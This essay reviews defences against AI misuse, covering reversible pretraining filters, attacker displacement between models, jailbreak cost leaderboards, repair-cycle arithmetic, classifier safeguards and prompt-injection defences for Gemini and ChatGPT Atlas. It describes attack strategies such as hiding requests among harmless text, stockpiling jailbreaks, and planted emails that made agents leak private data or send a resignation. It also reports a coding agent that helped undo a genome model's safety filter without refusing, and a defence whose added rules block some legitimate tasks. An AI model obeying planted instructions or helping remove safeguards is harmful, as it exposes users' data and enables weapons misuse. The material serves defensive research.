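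The filtered models did much worse on multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, but just as well on unrelated tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) similarly reported that a filter at Anthropic lowered accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to random guessing and left useful abilities intact.

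Even without retraining, a filtered model can use the missing information if somebody supplies it along with a question, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding Circuit Breakers helped, because the method interferes with how the model processes harmful material from any source. But no combination they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

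### Whether missing knowledge must be slow to relearn

A model with no trace of the dangerous material can still learn it quickly. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows this with several examples, the simplest of which is a model with a single weight a. The model's input x is either +1 or −1, the correct answer is x, and the output is a·x. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. The model's error is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One training step of size 1 therefore moves a to 1, which makes every answer correct.

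Now suppose the output is a·b·x, with two weights, a and b. If a = 0 and b = 1, the output is again always 0, and one training step is again enough to learn the task. If both weights are 0, the output is the same, but the slope of the loss is zero for both weights, so this kind of training never changes them. How fast a model relearns therefore depends partly on how its weights are arranged, and an attacker can sometimes rearrange them before training without changing the model's outputs.

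Rosati and colleagues took the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released and fine-tuned each version three times, for 293 steps, on questions about dangerous biology.

| Model | Accuracy on questions used in fine-tuning | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rearranged to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
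| Unfiltered, rearranged to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

They infer from the first column that filtering may add little or no resistance after accounting for the arrangement of the weights. The second column supports a weaker claim. A model can memorise the questions it trains on, so new questions are better evidence of recovered knowledge. On new questions, the filtered model's disadvantage shrank from about 15 points to 6. With three runs each, the remaining difference could be due to chance, but so could part of the narrowing. The comparison also uses the faster arrangement only for the filtered model. An attacker could look for a faster arrangement for the unfiltered model too, which might widen the gap again.

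The last row shows that a model can appear tamper-resistant without any filtering. This is a good reason to distrust step counts, though an attacker who knew about the rearrangement could try to reverse it. In their discussion, Rosati and colleagues say that their result limits what a developer can guarantee and that filtering may still be useful, which is more cautious than their introduction.

### A filter for protein models

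Biologists use models that learn from protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. These models can predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein. They are usually released with open weights, and some developers have left data about viruses out of training as a precaution.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how well this works in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data, and compared each model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation between predictions and measurements for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but only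 0.071 in the filtered ones. For other proteins, the increases were almost equal, at 0.232 and 0.231. The filter was therefore selective and had more effect on larger models, but its effect on viruses was uneven. In the largest model, the team could be confident that predictions had worsened for only one family of viruses.

They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the excluded data. At every model size, average performance on viral proteins returned to the level of the unfiltered model within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in the original training. For the largest model, the computing time cost $47 to $79. AISI's summary describes the filter as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

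The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and the type of model they chose is relatively poor at predicting viral proteins even without a filter. They measured predictive performance but did not estimate how much harm the recovered ability would enable.

These results conflict less with those of O'Brien and colleagues than the summaries suggest. In 2025, AISI reported that filtering can be over ten times more effective against retraining than defences added afterwards. Maiwald and colleagues don't dispute this, but they read the same experiment as showing that the filter can be undone in up to 10,000 steps, and estimate that an attacker who already had suitable data could do it for less than $100. These claims can both be true because the defences added afterwards were so easy to remove. The results are harder to reconcile with a remark by Stephen Casper, one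 of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, who said in the University of Oxford's announcement that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The protein models did reacquire what the filter had kept from them, and the language models' resistance is known only for the amounts of training that researchers have tried.

The disagreement with Rosati and colleagues is more real, because they retested the same language models and dispute why the models were slow to relearn. But they stopped after 293 steps, so they did not measure how much training a full recovery would take.

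### What a number of steps is worth

The number of training steps a model resists, such as 10,000, is an awkward measure of the effort needed to remove its safeguard, because steps vary in size. Each step in the protein experiment used 262,144 tokens, while each step in *Deep Ignorance* used about 30,000. Ten thousand of the smaller steps contain as much text as fewer than 1,200 of the larger ones. Rearranging the weights also changes how much a step achieves.

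Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single retraining run on the *Deep Ignorance* model costs about $50. A safeguard ten times weaker would cost about $5 to remove, so a tenfold improvement adds only $45 to the attacker's costs. That may deter someone who is merely curious, but it won't deter anyone with a serious purpose.

Retraining also has to be paid for only once, because whoever does it can publish the new weights for everyone else to download. If one person spends $80 and a thousand people use the result, the cost averages 8 cents each. Jailbreaks can spread too, but the developer of a hosted model can respond to them.

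The cost matters only if it exceeds what the most determined attacker would pay, or at least what that attacker would pay for another way to get the same help. The cost a safeguard can usefully impose has a ceiling, because someone with enough resources could train their own harmful model. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites this ceiling to explain why its defence is aimed only at attackers with small budgets. The defence adds a component that blocks the training signal from harmful examples, and the paper claims protection against someone with a single graphics processor and about a hundred such examples. This claim excludes attackers who delete or replace the component. Anyone who has all the weights in usable form could try that, so the defence also needs a way to lock part of the model, which the paper assumes is available.

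Larger models may be more expensive to retrain. Between the two largest protein models, size rose 4.6-fold and the cost of recovery rose three- to sixfold. If cost kept rising in proportion to size, retraining a model a hundred times larger than the largest one would cost up to about $8,000. That would deter many individuals but few organisations. However, this estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, which come from single runs.

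An attacker needs skill and data as well as computing time. The skill is becoming easier to get. In a case study in GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, someone with no expertise in biology used a coding agent to undo the data filter of a genome model in a single weekend, and the agent never refused.

Data may be the more lasting obstacle. The estimates of $50 and $80 both assume that the attacker already has the right material. For proteins, most of it is public. But when Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, the models stayed weak on most of those and did about as well as before on the others, so they had not made up for the missing data by generalising from related viruses. If the only good source of some dangerous knowledge is a restricted dataset, an attacker with the filtered weights would first have to obtain or recreate that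 dataset, which could cost far more than the retraining.

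## Attackers who switch to another target or method

Someone who wants help with something harmful may find it easier to use another model than to retrain or jailbreak a protected one. Criminologists call this kind of switching displacement, and have studied it for decades among burglars, car thieves and other offenders.

Displacement takes several forms. A thief who can't start a new car may take an older one, which is a change of target. A fraudster who can't copy the chip in a payment card may use the card's number online, which is a change of method. Offenders can also move to a street without patrols, wait until the patrol has left, or take up a different kind of crime.

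A control sometimes has the opposite effect and reduces harm to things it doesn't cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, part of a guide for American police, gives two reasons. Offenders hear about a control but don't know how far it extends, so they overestimate the risk elsewhere. They may also conclude that this kind of crime is no longer worth the effort anywhere. The effect is especially strong when protection is hidden, because if thieves can't tell which cars have a security device, every car seems riskier to steal.

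### What a test of the target leaves out

The net benefit of a control has three parts:

net benefit = harm prevented at the target − harm moved elsewhere + harm prevented by spread

A test of the protected target measures only the harm prevented there. In an invented example, 200 people a year use company A's model to commit fraud, each causing $10,000 in losses. A new safeguard stops 180 of them, preventing $1.8 million in losses. Of those, 100 give up and 80 turn to company B's less capable model, where 60 succeed and cause $6,000 in losses each, or $360,000 in total. Ten people who would have used company C's model assume that it has the same safeguard and never try, which prevents another $100,000 in losses. The net benefit is $1,800,000 − $360,000 + $100,000 = $1,540,000.

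In this case, a third of the people the safeguard stopped went on to commit fraud elsewhere, but only a fifth of the harm moved. The share of harm could easily have been the larger of the two. If those 60 people had found a method that caused losses of $35,000 each, they would have caused $2.1 million of harm elsewhere, and the safeguard would have increased total harm by $200,000, even though most of the people it stopped did no further damage.

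Comparing a protected target with an unprotected one can overstate the benefit of protection if attackers move between them. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 thefts a year. Police patrols cut thefts in one to 60, but 20 of the missing thefts move to the other, which now has 120. The gap between the neighbourhoods is 60 thefts, but the total has fallen by only 20. If the benefit of the patrols instead spreads to the comparison area, crime falls there too, and the patrols look less useful than they are.

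### Metal detectors in airports

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings became much rarer. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examines what else changed, using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 on different kinds of attack by transnational terrorists. It uses vector autoregression, which predicts the number of attacks of each kind from recent numbers of every kind, and adds terms for the start of new policies. This approach can detect a rise in one kind of attack that accompanies a fall in another.

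Enders and Sandler found that the metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats but increased kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers occupy a building and hold hostages. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders explains that terrorist groups economise on scarce resources much as businesses do, so they switch to similar attacks when one kind requires more resources. The fall in diplomatic incidents doesn't fit this explanation, but Enders and Sandler also found that some kinds of attack are complements, meaning that a policy against one also reduces the other.

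The evidence for displacement is only suggestive, because terrorism changed for many reasons in the 1970s and there was no comparison case without metal detectors. Public Safety Canada, summarising a later systematic review, reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism. It accepts that metal detectors reduce hijackings but says only that they may displace attackers to other methods, such as assassinations. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, rates airport screening "Promising", but the rating covers only hijackings and doesn't account for any increase in other attacks.

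Counting attacks can also be misleading. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that when terrorists attacked people instead of guarded facilities, there may have been fewer recorded incidents but greater human harm.

### Thieves who turn to older cars

An engine immobiliser blocks a car's electrical circuits when the key isn't in the ignition, so a thief can't start the car by hot-wiring it. The European Union made the device compulsory in new cars from October 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) studied the effect on theft using Dutch records for 24 car models from 1995 to 2008. The rule suited such a study unusually well, because whether a car had the device depended on when it was built and not on how likely thieves were to want it. The study also allowed for differences between car models, car ages and calendar years.

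Van Ours and Vollaard estimated changes in the natural logarithm of the theft rate. The table converts these to percentages.

| Comparison | Change in logarithm | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with an immobiliser, compared with cars without one | −0.72 | −51% |
| Cars without one, after immobilisers became standard in that model, compared with before | +0.26 | +30% |
| Cars with an immobiliser, compared with cars before it became standard | −0.46 | −37% |

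The first row exaggerates the benefit, as the comparison of the two neighbourhoods did, because thieves had apparently moved to older cars, which widened the gap between the two groups. The last row removes this effect. However, the estimated rise in thefts of older cars is imprecise, and the data are nearly consistent with no rise.

The working paper reports a net fall of 46% because it treats the logarithms as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. The version published in the *Economic Journal*, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), reports a net fall of 40% and calculates that preventing one theft requires fitting the device to 34 cars, at €50 each.

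Even the lower figure applies to a country where every car has an immobiliser. On average over the study, only 43% of the cars in the sample had one. If cars with and without the device started with the same risk of theft, a 37% fall for those with it outweighs a 30% rise for those without it only when more than about 45% of cars have it. In the early years, displacement may therefore have cancelled most of the gain. Displacement then faded as owners scrapped their older cars, which left thieves with fewer easy targets. A control that covers only new targets can show little benefit at first and still be worthwhile.

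The immobiliser worked best against thieves with little to gain. Thefts fell by about half for the two cheapest classes of car. For executive cars, which thieves had stolen about four times as often as the smallest cars, the estimated fall was 15%, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Joyriders who wanted any car that was easy to start tended to give up. Professionals could steal the key first or take the car on a truck, though these methods required more effort and risk. Thieves did not find a way to disable the immobiliser itself until about ten years after its introduction, and on average its effectiveness stayed roughly constant over that time.

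Van Ours and Vollaard found no sign that thieves had switched to motorcycles, but their only evidence was that motorcycle theft was falling, and it might have fallen faster without the immobilisers.

Research elsewhere also suggests a large effect. Farrell and Brown (2015) note that car theft in Australia and Canada fell earlier in regions that introduced immobilisers earlier. They also report that attempted thefts fell later than completed ones, which we would expect if thieves tried a few more times before giving up. Farrell's *The Great American Car Crime Decline* found that theft of vehicles with immobilisers in the United States fell 80% relative to a matched control group. Thieves switching to vehicles in the control group could have inflated that figure, although theft of older vehicles eventually fell too.

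Security measures in some homes may also protect the homes next to them. The Netherlands has required burglary-proof windows and doors in new homes since 1999. In *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?*, van Ours and Vollaard found that the rule reduced the annual burglary rate in new homes from 1.1% to 0.8%. Burglars also seemed to avoid older, less protected homes right next to the new ones. It was unclear whether the rule increased burglaries in older homes in general.

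### How often crime moves

Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making a particular crime harder or less rewarding in a particular setting. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, they started with more than 200 evaluations, but only 102 had looked for displacement or spread in any way. Two reviewers recorded whether the evidence from each check in those studies was consistent with either.

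| Kind of move | Checks | Displacement | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Spread was more common than displacement only for place, which accounted for nearly half of the checks. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared in 28% and spread in 17%. The common claim that the two are equally likely is based on the bottom row, which includes the place checks. For an attacker who works online, the categories other than place matter more than whether crime moved to the next street.

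The percentages also don't measure how much crime moved. A check that found a few displaced burglaries counts the same as one that found hundreds. Only 13 of the studies had enough data to compare the size of the two effects, and only for crime that moved to another place. In those studies, displacement was on average smaller than the reduction at the target. Older reviews had similar results. Eck (1993) found substantial displacement in three of 33 studies. Hesseling (1994) found no displacement in 40% of 55 studies and at least some in the rest.

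Later reviews have mainly studied whether crime moves to other places. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) concluded that displacement is far from inevitable and less likely than a spread of benefits. However, 3ie, an organisation that assesses evidence on development programmes, has low confidence in this review. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* covered 43 studies of larger areas and also found that displacement was uncommon.

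All these figures may be too low, because the offenders who move furthest from the original crime are the hardest to find in the statistics. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing acknowledges that offenders can move to places for which researchers have no data, or to crimes that victims rarely report or that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud.

### Four AI models under the same attacks

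In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), a comparison of AI models' safeguards that is relevant to attackers who switch targets. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced tester composed 500 more. The researchers tried these attacks on leading models from four companies, with harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

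The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. The tester's attacks added 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither the search nor the tester's attacks produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The team also estimated what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak in a chosen domain. These estimates are higher than the averages above, partly because they include the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable.

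| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosive | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

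The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower limit, not an amount the team spent. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 such attacks would work. An attacker would then need more than 300 attempts on average to succeed, and possibly far more. The team converted a limit of this kind into dollars. The figure applies only to attackers who search as the team did, with attacks fixed in advance, so the two stronger models have passed only a minimum test.

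According to FAR.AI's full report, $58 is enough to find a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that is universal in at least one domain. The report doesn't support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that the attack worked in every domain, because the random search found no universal jailbreaks for biology on any of the four models. The tester's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on an earlier version, Grok 4.3, and none on Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains, so the better protection for biology apparently didn't extend to them.

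The results are from June and July 2026 and may already be out of date. A later ranking by the security company F5, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, puts Grok 4.7 third but uses a different method.

### When the weakest model sets the limit

Suppose two models are equally useful to an attacker, but one costs $58 to jailbreak and the other more than $14,200. An attacker who knows this will use the first, and will be no worse off if the second model's developer doubles its protection. Improving the weaker model raises the attacker's costs, but only until another model becomes the cheapest to jailbreak. If only Grok 4.5, the $58 model, improved, the attacker could switch to Gemini 3.1 Pro for $278.

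More generally, let V be what a model's help is worth to an attacker, k the cost of jailbreaking it, and s the cost of switching to it. The attacker currently uses model A, and the best alternative is model B. However strong A's safeguards become, they can make the attacker worse off by at most

(V for A − k for A) − (V for B − k for B − s).

The limit is the gap between the attacker's best and next-best options, as in the earlier example of two routes to a prize. If model A was free to misuse, and model B is equally useful but costs $58 to jailbreak and $20 to switch to, the limit is $78. If B's help is worth $3,000 less to the attacker than A's, the limit rises to $3,078. If B can't help at all, the attacker loses everything that A provided. How well the whole group of models is protected therefore depends on the least protected model that is good enough for the attacker's purpose, which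 may not be the least protected model overall.

For biology, none of the four models was cheap to jailbreak in this test, but attackers have other options. In a 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute said that models with open weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Retraining a model with published weights may also cost less than $100. Attackers would still need an open model that is capable enough. F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average in 2026. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, a perfect safeguard on every closed model would keep a new ability from determined attackers for only about four months. Open models might lag further behind in dangerous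 abilities, though, if their developers leave dangerous material out of the training data and attackers can't easily obtain it.

Switching also takes effort and risks detection. An attacker may not know which model is weakest, and has to set up accounts and try attacks on several. Each failed attempt gives a company a chance to notice. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race between three outcomes, in which the attacker finds a vulnerable model, settles for something less severe, or gets caught. It says that an attacker is unlikely to give up after one model refuses, but the leaderboard tested models and collected no data on how attackers behave.

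### How often displacement is complete

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects displacement to depend on how motivated offenders are, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and how close other opportunities are. Thieves may have to explore a new area or learn a new skill first, and many crimes are worth committing only when they are very easy. If the local shop installs better security, a casual shoplifter won't cross town to steal elsewhere. Complete displacement therefore seems rare in ordinary crime, even allowing for moves that researchers missed.

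Switching is probably more common among people who misuse AI models, because another model is a few clicks away and takes almost no new skill to use. Timm and colleagues' tester didn't tailor the 500 attacks to any particular model, yet hundreds of them worked on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some people will still give up at the first refusal, as many joyriders did, and a safeguard on one model can then prevent the harm entirely. But someone who wants to build a weapon is more like the professional thief who steals the key. When an equally capable model is easy to jailbreak, it's reasonable to expect nearly all such attackers to move to it.

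## How fast attacks are found and how fast they are fixed

Attackers have to keep looking for ways past a model's safeguards if they can't get the same help from another model. The developer can watch for successful attacks and change the safeguards in response. Even if no version of the safeguards works for long, continual repairs may provide lasting protection by keeping attackers out most of the time.

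### The share of time an attack works

Suppose an attacker needs F hours on average to find a working attack, and the developer then needs P hours on average to notice and fix it. After the fix, the attacker starts searching again. Each cycle lasts F + P hours on average, so in the long run the attacker has a working attack for a fraction P/(F + P) of the time.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the older model and over seven hours for the newer one. The table shows how much this roughly 40-fold increase would help when fixes are slow and when they are fast.

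| Time to find an attack | Repair takes 24 hours | Repair takes one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 86% |
| 7 hours | 77% | 12.5% |

The share depends only on the ratio of F to P. A developer who can't make attacks take longer than 10 minutes to find could also lower the share from 99% to 77% by cutting the repair time from 24 hours to about 34 minutes. If the developer has published the model's weights, there is no repair, and the share approaches 100% however long attacks take to find.

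The Institute counted hours of expert work, but repair time is measured in clock hours. For someone who works seven hours a day, a seven-hour search takes a full day, which lowers the 77% to about 50%. But the share of time is a poor measure of harm if the attacker needs only a few minutes of access. Even a one-hour repair leaves them an hour, which may be enough to ask every question they have. The fix then protects only against later questions and other attackers.

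### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the developer notices every attack, that there is only one attacker, and that this attacker has no stock of unused attacks.

Repair time starts when the attack first works, so it includes the time the developer takes to notice it. If noticing takes 30 days and the fix takes an hour, an attacker who needs seven hours per search has a working attack 99% of the time. The result is worse if some attacks are never noticed. If one attack in ten goes unnoticed, the attacker will need ten searches on average to find one, which takes 79 hours if each search takes seven hours and each repair takes one (10 × 7 + 9 × 1). The attacker can then stop searching, at least until an unrelated change happens to break the attack.

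If ten attackers search independently and share what they find, the first success comes about ten times sooner, assuming each is equally likely to succeed in any given hour. An average search of seven hours shrinks to 42 minutes. If each repair takes an hour, the share of time that attackers have a working jailbreak rises from 12.5% to 59%. But a jailbreak that circulates widely will probably reach the developer too.

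An attacker can also keep searching while the current attack still works, and save any new attacks for later. The developer can't notice an attack that nobody has used, so a saved attack keeps working unless a fix for something else also blocks it. The share then rises to P/F, up to a maximum of 100%. With 24-hour repairs and seven-hour searches, the attacker finds more than three attacks for every one the developer fixes, and soon always has one that works. With one-hour repairs, saving attacks raises the share only from 12.5% to 14%, but an attacker who has saved twenty attacks for an important day can still use them one after another for twenty hours.

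### What the seven hours measured

The Institute's two times aren't fully comparable, because the tester found and applied an already public attack on the older model, while the newer model required a new one. The 10 minutes are therefore evidence of slow fixing as much as of easy finding, since the developer had not fixed a public attack. Under these attacks, the older model complied with 98% of the harmful requests and the newer one with 89%.

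Each time comes from a single test, and Davies, whose team does this work, calls time-to-jailbreak a "pretty rough metric". He said that whenever defenders made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. The seven hours may therefore understate how much the safeguards improved. The AI Security Institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop such an attack.

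The gain was also narrow, because the requests concerned biological misuse, which companies defend against most heavily. On one model, finding a universal jailbreak took five hours for biological requests and 10 minutes for another category. On two recent models from different companies, it took 30 minutes and five hours for the same category. The Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It still thinks strong safeguards are worth having on the most capable models, because they delay the point at which misuse becomes easy and give governments and others time to prepare.

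### Four versions of one safeguard

The Institute credits the progress to safeguards including one that Anthropic described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). One classifier checks what the user asks and another checks what the model answers. Anthropic trains both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called the "constitution". To cover a new threat, developers can change the list and generate new examples, which should make repairs faster. Anthropic tested the system in thousands of hours of red-teaming, in which people act as attackers.

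*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing at Anthropic found two kinds of attack on this design. Some attackers scattered a harmful request among harmless material, so that the classifier for questions missed it. Others had the model answer in disguised terms that looked innocent without the question. In response, the team used an "exchange classifier" that checks the answer together with the question while the model is still writing. They made it by letting the existing question classifier see the answers too, without training it specially for this job.

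That version took 50% more computation to run, so the team developed two that needed less. In the two-stage version, a small classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one. In the final version, a probe of the protected model's internal activity does the screening and adds almost no computation.

For each version, red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it got more than five of the questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

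| Version | High-risk attacks | Attempts | Attacks that worked on all eight questions | Computing cost (original = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The three newer versions together had 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the original. If they were no better than the original, a result this good would happen about one time in twenty. The evidence that the final version is the strongest is much weaker. If it were no better than the original, its 198,000 attempts would produce about four high-risk attacks on average, and one or none more than a tenth of the time. The team also changed the questions and prizes along the way, so the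 comparison isn't perfectly even.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025. But when they rebuilt the original design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so the new architecture can't account for most of the drop. The clearest gain is that the new design needs less computation. The original safeguard added about 23% to the computation needed to run the model, which made it harder to use widely.

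Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and the one successful attack took its finder 30 hours. These numbers give very different values for F. If a repair takes 24 hours, the attacker has a working attack 44% of the time using the 30-hour figure and 1.4% of the time using the 1,736-hour figure. The 30-hour figure excludes the time other people spent searching without success, so 1,736 hours is the better estimate for a typical participant. It is still rough, because with a single success the true average could be as low as about 300 hours. The most dangerous attackers are also not typical. Participants found no attack on the two-stage version that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

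A successful attack may also be less useful than it seems, because it can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions under two attacks that split up requests and disguised answers. Its score dropped from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. Based on this difference, they suggest that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's ability less.

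### Retraining on the attacks that worked

Google used a similar cycle to protect its Gemini models from prompt injection, but made most of the fix by training the model itself. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes automated searches for planted instructions that made Gemini 2.0 send a user's private data, such as a passport number, to the attacker. The researchers collected thousands of successful attacks, paired each with a safe response, and added the pairs to Gemini 2.5's training data.

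On a set of 1,799 prompts containing the old attacks, the success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. The team then used three search methods to look for new attacks on each model. The attacker planted text in an email in one scenario and in a calendar event in the other.

| Search method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
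| TAP (ordinary language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (ordinary language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random-looking text) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

On average, success fell by 47 percentage points. But an attacker would use whichever method works best, and TAP's success fell by 46 points with email and only 5 with the calendar. The training examples had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which suggests that part of the protection was tied to situations the model had seen. Some of the protection did carry over to the calendar, where the other two methods also became much less successful. Gemini 2.5 was more capable in general, and Shi and colleagues think this probably helped the attacks written in ordinary language.

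Retraining made TAP's best attack less reliable but no slower to find. Finding it took 2,160 queries in each scenario against Gemini 2.5, compared with 2,700 and 4,320 against Gemini 2.0. The test used the same three search methods that had supplied the training examples, so, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show how well retraining protects against other kinds of attack.

Adding a warning to the prompt not to reveal private information reduced TAP's success with the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had reduced it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, without the retraining, so the warning accounted for most of the reduction. However, users sometimes want an assistant to pass on private information, and the team suspects that the warning works less well against attacks with several steps.

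OpenAI also searches for attacks on its own browser agent, which reads web pages and acts on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that can test each idea in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one case, the attacker planted an email that led the agent to send the user's resignation to their boss instead of writing an out-of-office reply. After the search uncovered a new class of attack, OpenAI retrained the agent and strengthened the safeguards around it.

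If a developer finds and fixes attacks before outsiders do, outsiders take longer to find one that works. Suppose outsiders need seven hours to find an attack and the developer needs 24 hours to fix it. Outsiders then have a working attack 77% of the time. If the developer has already fixed half of the attacks they would find, their search takes 14 hours and that share falls to 63%. If the developer has fixed nine tenths, the search takes 70 hours and the share falls to 26%.

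The benefit therefore depends on how many of the attacks the developer finds would also have been found by outsiders. OpenAI reports that its attacker used strategies that hadn't appeared in human red-teaming or outside reports, but fixing an attack that no outsider would have found doesn't slow anyone down. The post gives no success rates or repair times from which to judge the effect. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and thinks it is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

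### A defence that writes its own rules

Retraining a large model takes time, so some researchers store the fixes outside it. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (September 2026), Le, Gondi and colleagues give an AI agent a growing library of security rules. After each task, a judge (another call to the same language model) reads the full record. If the judge finds that the agent did something harmful, the system turns the failure into a general rule about what to check and how to respond. Before each later task, the system adds the most relevant rules from the library to the agent's instructions, so a fix takes effect from the next task.

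In one test, an automated attacker worked through a series of harmful requests, revising its prompts according to the agent's replies. It succeeded on 23.4% of requests when the agent had no defence. The researchers then defended the agent with a library of rules prompted by earlier attacks. The attacker succeeded on 13.4% of requests over the whole series when they stopped adding rules after the first 100 requests, and on 9.4% when they kept adding them. The rules from the first 100 requests therefore provided 10 of the 14 percentage points of protection, which is good evidence that the rules cover more than the particular attacks that prompted them.

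Another attacker, tested on a different model, succeeded on 98 of 100 requests without a defence and on 10 with the rule library. The median number of rounds in its successful attacks rose from 3 to 11.5 with the library. Several of the ten successes came at the start, when the library was still empty. The attacker succeeded on 100 and 93 requests against two fixed defences.

Le and colleagues ran these tests on their own system, with attackers who could only send queries and had a fixed budget for each request. The defence adds a new rule only if the judge notices a failure. Because the agent and the judge are the same model, an attack that misleads the agent might also mislead the judge, and no rule would be added. They did not test other judges.

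Continual repair can make the agent less useful, which the formula does not account for. Some legitimate tasks include a step that looks harmful by itself, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge marks such a task as harmful, and the resulting rule can block similar tasks later. On one set of harmless tasks, the agent scored 66.9% without rules, 64.7% with a fixed library and 63.1% with a library that kept growing. These losses are small, but the trials were short, and a defence in real use might keep adding rules for years.

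### Nine rounds of Go

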